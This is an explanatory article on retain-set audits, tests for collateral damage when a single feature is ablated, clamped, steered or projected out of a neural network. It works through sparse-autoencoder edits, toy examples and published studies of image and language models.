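# Retain-set audits: checking what else breaks when a feature is removed from a neural network

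## Features, and what it means to remove one

A retain-set audit is a test for side effects in an edited neural network. Researchers can switch off or alter a single internal feature to remove one behaviour, such as a language model's knowledge of dangerous biology or an image classifier's ability to recognise one kind of object, but the same feature may also contribute to other behaviours. The audit therefore compares the edited network with the original on a retain set, a collection of tasks whose results should stay the same. Any loss of performance or change of behaviour on these tasks is collateral damage.

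### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, h. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, h has 2,304 entries. Most edits change the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

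A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space, and the dot product h·v measures how far h points along it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. Its second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

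A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in such a space. When the features were often active, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

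The extra features cause interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up whatever lies along its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, then recovers the right answer exactly. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, but if all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

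Some overlap is unavoidable. For d unit directions in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs. With 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 0.02. That is small for any one pair, but overlap in trained models is uneven. Templeton and colleagues found that features with nearby directions tend to have related meanings. For example, the neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Overlap is one reason damage from an edit can spread.

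### The sparse autoencoder equation

To edit a feature, one first has to find it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, both write the result in this form:

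h = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector of length one that gives the direction of one feature. The number fᵢ is that feature's activation on the current token, which the SAE's encoder computes from h. In standard designs fᵢ is zero or positive, and for most features on most tokens it is zero, in which case the feature is silent. The bias b is a vector that is the same for every token. The sum of b and all the fᵢvᵢ is the reconstruction, ĥ. The last term, ε = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture on this token. Training reduces the size of ε and penalises the use of many features at once.

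In practice ε is large. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier scaling results in which the error falls as the dictionary widens, but towards a constant above zero. The model also depends on what the error contains. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream from their analysis of two language models, performance collapsed.

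So a "feature" is partly a product of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, and their largest had eleven more specific ones. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. Switching off a feature removes one entry from one dictionary, and the same knowledge may remain elsewhere in the model, including in ε.

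### The edits

Several different operations go by the name of removing a feature. Three of them follow one formula. To force feature i to a chosen value c, replace h by

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)vᵢ

Zero ablation sets c = 0, giving h′ = h − fᵢvᵢ, which subtracts exactly the feature's contribution. Mean ablation sets c to the feature's average activation over some dataset, sometimes with a separate average for each position in the text. Clamping sets c to any fixed number, often a negative one. A negative clamp pushes h in the direction opposite to the feature, which the SAE itself never does because its encoder never produces negative activations.

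Two further edits make no use of fᵢ. Steering adds the same multiple of a direction everywhere, h′ = h + αv. Projecting out a direction removes the whole component of h along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

This last operation often goes by the name of directional ablation, which invites confusion with zero ablation.

A small example shows how much they differ. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations h = (x, y), and its SAE has two features with overlapping directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so v₁·v₂ = 0.6. The bias b is zero, and the encoder computes f₁ = ReLU(x − 0.75y) and f₂ = ReLU(1.25y − 0.5). On token A the activation is (3.3, 4.4), which gives f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 5, so feature 1 is inactive. On token B the activation is (5.3, 4.4), which gives f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 5. On both tokens the error ε is (0.3, 0.4). Suppose we now edit feature 1.

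| Edit | New activation | Token A (feature 1 silent) | Token B (feature 1 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3.3, 4.4) | (5.3, 4.4) |
| Zero ablation | h − f₁v₁ | (3.3, 4.4) | (3.3, 4.4) |
| Mean ablation, with mean 0.5 | h + (0.5 − f₁)v₁ | (3.8, 4.4) | (3.8, 4.4) |
| Clamp to −10 only where active | h + (−10 − f₁)v₁ if f₁ > 0 | (3.3, 4.4) | (−6.7, 4.4) |
| Clamp to −10 at every token | h + (−10 − f₁)v₁ | (−6.7, 4.4) | (−6.7, 4.4) |
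| Steering with α = −4 | h − 4v₁ | (−0.7, 4.4) | (1.3, 4.4) |
| Projecting out v₁ | h − (h·v₁)v₁ | (0, 4.4) | (0, 4.4) |

Zero ablation leaves token A alone, because there was nothing to subtract. Projection moves it by 3.3, even though feature 1 was silent there. Of that 3.3, a share of 3 belongs to feature 2, which leans towards v₁ (5 × 0.6), and the remaining 0.3 comes from the error. Only a token whose activation is exactly perpendicular to v₁ would escape, and with real-valued activations that almost never happens. A zero-ablated feature, by contrast, is silent on most tokens of ordinary text, and on those the edit does nothing at that layer. (Later layers can still carry a change over from other tokens in the same text where the feature was active.)

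Projection is also usually broad in where it is applied. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies it at all layers and token positions, so that the model can never represent the direction in its residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same across the 80 layers of a language model, since later layers could otherwise write the component back in. Projecting out the direction under study reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 completions to 9 in one set of prompts, and from 23 to 5 in another. Projecting out a random direction left the behaviour about as common as before, at 19 and 23, but changed the text of 42 of the 50 completions in one set and 44 in the other. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether to count any change in wording as damage, or only a change in the result.

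Edits differ in where they apply as well as in their formula. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token of every input. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, clamp only where the feature is already active. Their study also shows why a researcher might clamp a feature to a negative value. They edited a biology feature in a small Gemma model and tested it on a multiple-choice question that the model had answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Zero ablation had no noticeable effect. The probability began to fall when they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with equal confidence. The feature's highest activation on the biology text was 10.88, so the clamp that worked was about twice as large, with the opposite sign. Templeton and colleagues also had to clamp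 features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features stay active and carry much of the same meaning. When they clamped to a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense.

Zero ablation can still change a model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Removing another, which a standard statistical method had ranked as the most important, barely changed the probability, although this edit changed the activations four times as much. The example shows that the size of an edit is an unreliable guide to its effect, but they picked it after the fact to illustrate this point,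 so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

### Keeping the error term

A careless way to make any of these SAE edits is to encode h, change fᵢ, decode, and pass the result to the next layer, which drops the reconstruction error ε. In the example, zero-ablating feature 1 this way changes token A from (3.3, 4.4) to (3, 4). Feature 1 was inactive on that token, so the whole change comes from dropping ε. In a real model, where ε can account for a third of the variance, dropping it may easily hurt performance more than removing one feature does, and an audit would then wrongly attribute the SAE's error to the feature.

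Adding the error ε back fixes this. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, clamp the feature inside the reconstruction and leave the error unchanged. The formula h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)vᵢ gives the same result because it starts from the original activation and changes only one feature's term. Guo and colleagues use this formula to define their ablations, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts whole sets of features from the original activation, with random sets of the same size as a control. Setting c equal to fᵢ should leave the activation unchanged, which is a convenient check that the code is correct.

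In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead drop ε from both sides of the comparison, measuring the model running on the edited reconstruction against the model running on the unedited one. This isolates the feature just as well at the layer of the edit. But later layers are nonlinear, so the same subtraction can have a different effect on a model that has already lost part of its activations. The error-preserving version is better for an audit, which should measure what the edit does to the model people actually use.

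### Forget set, retain set and the audit

The idea of testing on two sets comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some of the training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) gave three motives for it: privacy, security against data planted by an attacker, and usability. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) calls the part of the training data D that a user wants removed the forget set, and the rest of D the retained dataset. Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the resulting model from one trained from scratch on the retained data alone.

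A feature edit does not meet that standard, and usually is not meant to. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits, whose owner deletes the output for the digit 9 so that every picture of a 9 gets a random label from 0 to 8. The network may still hold all its information about nines, even though its output no longer shows it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should keep its strict meaning, and that suppression, refusal and similar methods need other names and baselines. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is not unlearning in the strict sense, because it changes activations and leaves the knowledge in the weights.

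For feature edits, the terms "forget set" and "retain set" have shifted from describing training data to describing tests. The forget set contains the inputs or tasks on which the edit should change behaviour, and the retain set contains those on which behaviour should stay the same. There is no retrained model to compare with, so the original model is the reference.

The auditor first measures the original model on both sets, then makes the edit with its layer, positions and strength fixed, and then measures both sets again with the same inputs and scoring. The change on the forget set shows whether the edit worked, and the change on the retain set is the collateral damage. The choice of retained tasks is a separate question, and it matters because an audit can only detect damage on the tasks it includes.

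Muhamed and colleagues ran such a comparison on Farrell and colleagues' clamping method, using a small Gemma model. The forget set was a test of hazardous biology, and the retain set had questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging. They kept only questions that the original model answered correctly under every ordering of the options, so it started at 100% on both sets. After the edit, it scored 59.2% on the forget set and 99.0% on the retain set. They had chosen among many settings of the edit by requiring at least 99% on the retain set, so a high score there was guaranteed. Three of the four retained subjects stayed at 100%, while human aging, the one closest to biology, fell to 96.5%.

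## Driving one class is different from serving only that class

Muhamed and colleagues aimed their edit at biology, but the model also did worse on some questions about human aging. If a feature fires on biology, it doesn't follow that removing it will hurt performance on biology and nothing else. That inference conflates three claims about a feature and a class A.

A feature is selective for class A if it is more active on inputs from A than on inputs from other classes. It is a driver of A if removing it sharply lowers accuracy on A. It is specific to A if removing it harms accuracy on A and little else. A researcher can measure selectivity from the activations alone. Identifying a driver requires removing the feature and testing the network on A. Measuring specificity, which can be done with several formulas, also requires testing it on the other classes.

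### A toy classifier

An image classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. In this example, we use one typical image from each of three classes, A, B and C. On each image, the highest-scoring wrong class, called the rival, scores 2. One feature adds its activation to the correct class's score and nothing to the rival's, so zero ablation lowers the correct class's score by that activation.

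| Image | Feature's activation | Correct class, before | Correct class, after | Rival | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Wrong |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Wrong |
| C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Right |

The feature is most active on A, and A fails without it, so it is both selective for A and a driver of A. But it is not specific to A, because B also fails without it. C loses as many points as B but does not fail, because it has 4 points of evidence from elsewhere.

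A selective feature doesn't necessarily drive its class either. Suppose that 3 of C's other points come from a second feature, which fires only on images of C. Removing that feature alone lowers C's score from 6 to 3, which is still higher than the rival's, so the network still predicts C.

The general condition is short. Let s be the score of the correct class and r the rival's score. Let f be the feature's activation, and let w and u be the weights with which it feeds into the correct class and the rival. Removing the feature changes the correct class's lead from s − r to

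(s − r) − f(w − u)

so the answer becomes wrong when f(w − u) is larger than the original lead. Selectivity compares values of f across classes. It contains no information about the weights or about how large a lead each class has. If u is larger than w, removing the feature widens the lead, and the class can even gain from the edit.

### Selective units in image networks

Researchers argued over these distinctions before sparse autoencoders came into use. They worked with single units of image networks, where a unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional network, one filter with its responses across the whole image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience:

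selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If the toy feature does not activate on images of the rival class, its averages on the other three classes are 2, 2 and 0. Their mean is 4/3, so the index is about 0.38.

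They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, gave broadly similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that it may be misleading to explain a network through its most selective units or to search for the input that excites a unit most.

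Part of this result depends on pooling the layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of fully connected networks by selectivity and removed them cumulatively. Selectivity was again a poor guide to importance across the whole network, but within a single layer of the ReLU networks, the more selective neurons did matter more. Typical selectivity differs so much between layers that pooling them hides this relation, an example of Simpson's paradox. An auditor who uses selectivity to shortlist features should therefore compare them only within one layer.

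Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic problem in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which was that Morcos and colleagues had summed up the damage in one number for the whole test set. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations on networks that recognise objects or places, and measured accuracy for each class. In the last convolutional layer of a place-recognition network, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy across 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

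Such losses barely change overall accuracy. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by about 0.06 points. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point. But in the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

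The worst of 365 class results will be bad whichever unit is removed, so these maxima need a control. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's coordinates and removed directions from the rotated set instead of single units. The worst-class losses were smaller, which suggests that the network concentrates evidence for particular classes in particular units. The classes damaged by removing a unit also made sense given the images that activated it.

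With accuracy read this way, removing a more selective unit did less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class its removal would damage most. The classifier was right for 38% of units from networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore real evidence about what a unit drives, though the classifier was still wrong more often than right.

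### Drivers of several classes

The same experiments show that a unit can drive one class and also serve others. The waterfall unit also supported fountains and hot springs. Another unit, which responded to trade signs on a white background, mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which a person might not think to test together.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units from a tiny network that reads handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy. Removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the other four. Removing unit 19 mainly lowered accuracy on the digit 1. Both units drive the digit 1, but a test on that digit alone would not show how differently they affect the others. Removing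 unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. The first hidden layer has only 20 units, so each one matters far more than a unit or feature in a large model would, and effects of this size shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

Sharing of this kind also occurs outside vision. In an audio model studied in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), researchers switched off 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell on both emotions and fluctuated slightly on the rest. An edit to those neurons aimed only at angry speech would also have damaged recognition of happy speech. On music genres, switching off class-specific neurons improved accuracy on country and pop, whereas switching off random neurons had no effect.

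### What single-unit ablation misses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to the method that both sides had used. Removing a unit from a finished network tests a network that was trained with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

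So networks can perform well with little selectivity in their individual units. This matters more for theories of how networks work than for an audit, because the auditor wants to know how removing one feature affects a finished model, whatever that model learned in training.

Leavitt and Morcos's other objection, which applies directly to audits, is that when several units carry the same evidence, removing any one of them may change very little. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the evidence doesn't matter. In the toy classifier, for example, class C still wins with a score of 4 after losing the shared feature, and with a score of 3 after losing the C-only feature. Removing both leaves it with 1, and the rival wins. Removing each feature separately would therefore show no errors on C, even though C needs at least one of the two.

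This happens in real networks too. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Zhou and colleagues removed, for each class, the units whose removal hurt it most. Removing five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference. A retained class may therefore pass the audit when either of two edits is made alone but fail when both are made, so the auditor has to test the combination.

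Training also affects how widely a network spreads evidence across its units. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, applied to its last convolutional layer. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class than it did without dropout, while removing one from the layer before did more. A list of drivers therefore applies only to the trained network it was made for, and a retrained version needs a new list.

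### The tower feature

The experiments described so far removed single units, whereas Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The edits produced all three cases from the toy classifier's arithmetic, including a class that gained. The network was an 18-layer image classifier fine-tuned on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Flovik trained the SAE on the 512 numbers that feed the final layer. Unlike the designs described earlier, this SAE allows negative activations.

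The edit is also different, because it permanently changes the weights of the final layer. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from activation entry j to class i, and cⱼ is the j-th entry of the feature's direction, suppression with strength α replaces the weight by

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature instead. When Flovik suppressed the feature most strongly associated with churches, accuracy on churches fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes changed little. By the definitions above, this feature is selective for churches, drives them and is nearly specific to them.

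Another feature responded to towers. The test images that activated it most were churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches "largely unaffected". Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly when Flovik suppressed the feature and fell slightly when Flovik strengthened it.

Flovik's explanation is that some older petrol pumps are column-shaped and the network has little else to recognise them by, while it can recognise churches by other things, such as stained glass and steeples. Petrol pumps are like B in the toy classifier, and churches are like C. Someone who used the top images to choose one class to protect from this edit could easily have chosen churches, which didn't need protection.

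The chain saws are harder to explain. Flovik suggests that the network has learned a spurious negative link, so that evidence of a tower counts against a chain saw. That would be the case where u is larger than w. But chain saws may instead share some activation entries with the tower feature. Shrinking every weight attached to entry j has the same effect on the scores as shrinking entry j of the activation, and it does so on every image, whether or not the image contains a tower. Subtracting the feature's own activation, as in zero ablation, would mainly change the images on which the feature is strongly active, which would help separate the two explanations. The effect on chain saws was small, and this is a single feature in a single network.

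Flovik also measured how much each class depends on its main feature, by asking how strong the suppression must be before the class fails. Write z for the correct class's score on an image, leaving out the constant bias, and x for the activation. For weak edits the score falls in a straight line, z − αR, where R = Σⱼ|cⱼ|wᵢⱼxⱼ. It reaches zero at

α_crit ≈ z/R

A low threshold means that the class relies heavily on the feature. A class can fail before reaching the threshold, because its score only has to fall below another class's, as B's did in the toy classifier with a score of 1. In the 18-layer network, the threshold was close to the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. The gap was larger in a vision transformer, a different design of image network. Flovik suspects this is because the transformer's scores are spread more evenly across classes, so another class's score becomes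 the highest sooner.

The thresholds varied between classes and depended on how the classifier was trained. Flovik could reduce accuracy to nearly zero on every class when the classifier had been fine-tuned with batches of 8 to 16 images, but only on some classes when the batches had 64 to 128. In contrast, ten SAEs trained from different random starts on the same classifier gave nearly identical curves for the church class. This is reassuring for an auditor because it suggests that the reliance is mostly a property of the classifier rather than of one particular SAE.

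Flovik repeated the work on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and found more features that several classes shared. One was strongly active on images of babies, boys and girls. Moderately suppressing a feature associated mainly with aquarium fish lowered accuracy on that class with limited side effects, but stronger suppression affected other classes more. Steering with the same feature gave almost the same pattern, so Flovik attributes the problem to the SAE's features rather than the editing method.

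### Top-activating examples and per-class tests

Researchers usually name a feature after its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly. These examples are reasonable for guessing which classes to test, but they can't replace the test because they show where f is large but not the weights or the leads.

Suppressing a feature may not change the predicted class, even on the images that activate it most strongly. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers suppressed eight selected features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time, across the whole image. The correct class's score fell by 0.098 on average, compared with almost no drop for random features. The predicted class never changed on the 50 images that activated each feature most.

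*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something, and some of its features each fired for a particular name. When the correct answer was the name a feature fired for, removing that feature reduced the correct name's lead over the other name in the sentence by 0.67 on average. Removing it had essentially no effect on other sentences. The effect was narrow, but too small to make these features drivers. With the five most selective features removed together, the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time.

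A component can be highly active without helping the model reach the correct answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares the most active components of a vision transformer with those that contribute most to its answer. It found that the two groups diverge in the late layers, where the most active components come to work against the correct class. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found that more active units were generally more important to a task, but many very active units had little importance.

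The examples can also mislead about what the feature detects. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a feature labelled "Despair" whose highest activation in one image was on a patch of background floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a feature can fire on one patch because of what is in another.

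A feature's label can also be a poor guide to what an edit will do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature of a Qwen language model whose top examples were statements such as an AI denying that it has personal thoughts or emotions. An auditor who assumed the feature simply produced such disclaimers would expect them to become rarer when it was pushed down, but not when it was pushed up. On eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers sampled for each setting, disclaimers became rarer at both extremes.

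## How the damage reaches other behaviour

Suppressing the tower feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps because the final layer used that feature to identify them. Most edits are followed by many more layers, so damage can also arise in less obvious ways. Another task may depend on the same feature or on a direction that overlaps with it. The SAE feature may also represent something else. A strong edit can put the network in a state it never normally enters, and attention can carry the change to other tokens. An auditor who finds damage should try to distinguish these causes, because they call for different remedies.

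### Genuine reuse

Suppose a language model can translate words or give their opposites, depending on a few examples in the prompt. Both tasks might depend on the same feature, which represents "continue the pattern above". Removing that feature would break both tasks, however precise the edit.

Hoang and colleagues found SAE features that recur across several tasks of this kind. They zeroed small sets of these features at the last position of the prompt, this time keeping the reconstruction error. On one task, removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Depending on the SAE and the task, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 points. These ablations show that a set of features matters to a task, but showing that two tasks share the set requires removing exactly the same features and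 testing both tasks.

If the damage occurs because another task reuses the feature, zero ablation is enough to cause it, and the damage appears on inputs where the feature was active. Restoring the feature's original value in the computation that uses it for the damaged task should then repair that task, even if the rest of the network still receives the edited value.

### Overlapping directions

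A task can also suffer without needing the feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, estimates how far an edit moves other features. Let h be the activation at the edited layer, and let u_j = φ_j(h) be the activation of some feature j in a later layer, where φ_j stands for everything the network computes in between. The edit adds α times the direction d_f of the edited feature. In steering, α is the chosen multiple, and in an ablation or clamp it is the factor c − fᵢ from the earlier formula. Over a small step, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

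Δu_j = φ_j(h + αd_f) − φ_j(h) ≈ α ∇φ_j(h)·d_f

The gradient ∇φ_j(h) points in the direction in which u_j rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. The change in feature j is therefore roughly the size of the edit times the gradient's component along the edited direction.

Under this formula, feature j moves whenever its gradient has a component along d_f, even if the two features respond to entirely different subjects. In the simplest case, a later unit computes ReLU(r·h + b). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) calls r a readout vector. The gradient is r when the unit is active and zero when it is silent, so the estimate is α r·d_f for an active unit and zero for a silent one.

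The two-dimensional example used earlier to compare edits illustrates this effect. On token B, h = (5.3, 4.4) contains 2 units of feature 1, which points along (1, 0), 5 units of feature 2, which points along (0.6, 0.8), and a small error. Suppose a later unit reads feature 2 along feature 2's own direction, with b = 0. It gets 6.7 instead of 5, because the overlap with feature 1 adds 1.2 and the error adds 0.5. Zero-ablating feature 1 changes the reading by −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, to 5.5, which is closer to the correct value. Clamping feature 1 to −10 changes the reading by −12 × 0.6 = −7.2, to −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero and the unit no longer detects feature 2.

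Comparing zero ablation with increasingly negative clamps can help separate accidental overlap from reuse. If the overlap is accidental, zero ablation should do little harm because it removes interference that was already there, and the damage should grow as the clamp becomes more negative. If a task needs the feature, zero ablation alone should hurt performance on it. The test isn't decisive, because later layers may have adapted during training to the interference they usually receive.

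Two feature directions can overlap without an edit to one changing how the other is read. A unit that reads feature 2 along (0, 1.25) gets 5.5 before and after any edit to feature 1, because its readout vector is perpendicular to feature 1's direction. This example shows that a readout vector perpendicular to the other features is enough for a perfect linear readout, although Masip and colleagues state that the feature's own direction must be perpendicular to them. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, however, not every feature can have a readout vector perpendicular to all the others. With the typical overlap of about 0.02 calculated earlier for Gemma 2 2B, an edit of size 20 moves a reading by only about 0.4, but it affects thousands of possible readers at once, and it has a much larger effect on those whose readout vectors are close to the edited direction.

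Duan tested whether such geometry predicts side effects, using 300 features in each of four language models. The edit added one unit of a feature's direction at the last token, and Duan counted how many later features moved by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Statistics computed before the edit did predict the spread, but the most useful one differed between models. It was the crowding of nearby directions in GPT-2 small, the feature's direct effect on the output scores in Pythia-70M, and the geometry of the SAE's encoder in Gemma 2 2B. Crowding is a reason to test a feature more carefully, but not a reliable warning in every model. Duan measured movement in other features, and a good deal of movement can leave a task's answer unchanged if the correct answer has a large lead.

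In a toy network, researchers can control how much two features overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a network that stores 16 features in four dimensions, and sets the angle between two of them, A and B. It trains the network to suppress B, then tests it on inputs that contain only A, only B, both, unrelated features, or nothing. The inputs with only A are the most informative for an audit because they don't contain B, so a change in A's output can't come from losing information about B.

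The straight-line estimate fails when the edit is large or when the network damps small changes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures this damping by rotating an activation towards a given direction, keeping its length fixed, and recording the smallest angle at which the response in later layers exceeds a threshold. This angle is smaller for some directions than for others. Damage may therefore be almost absent at one edit strength and appear suddenly at a slightly greater one, which a gradient taken at the unedited activation would not predict.

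### Absorption

The dictionary itself can join two properties in one feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied properties that form a hierarchy. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. An ideal SAE would represent these two properties with two features, but training penalises total activation, and merging the features lowers the total. If the properties lie along perpendicular directions with strength 1 each, two separate features have a total activation of 2. A single feature along their sum has an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the original activation equally well. The result, called absorption, is a "short" feature that also contains "starts with S", and a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

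They first produced it with four artificial properties and an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered each property when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged the two as described.

They then found a case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of one SAE fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "_short", where the underscore marks a leading space. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead. They found the direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as the main feature does on other words.

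In the decisive test, Chanin and colleagues ablated features while the model gave the first letter of a word, and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the others. On "_short", removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. They then projected the probe direction out of feature 1085's direction and ablated what remained. The effect on spelling disappeared, which showed that the damage had come from the general property stored in the feature, not from the part specific to the word.

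An edit that relies on feature labels can therefore remove too much or too little. Removing the "short" feature also removes information about the word's first letter, while removing the "starts with S" feature leaves that information intact for "short". An auditor can identify the problem by repeating the ablation with the general component projected out, but only if they already suspect which general property is involved. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They measured it on first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, so their results don't establish how common absorption is for more abstract subjects.

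### Activations outside the normal range

Sometimes the damage comes from the value that the edit puts in place of the original. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives a simple case, in which activations are always large and nearly constant along some direction. That direction carries no information about the input, but a later unit can still rely on it as a fixed offset. If the value is always about 10 and the unit subtracts 10 from it, setting the value to zero shifts the result by about −10 on every input, while replacing it with its mean changes almost nothing. Damage that appears under zero ablation but not under mean ablation is a sign of this problem. Most SAE features are less exposed to it because they are inactive on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for them.

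Large negative clamps are more of a concern because features don't take such values in normal operation. Templeton and colleagues usually clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their observed maximum. At far more extreme values the model produced nonsense, which is little evidence of what a feature normally does.

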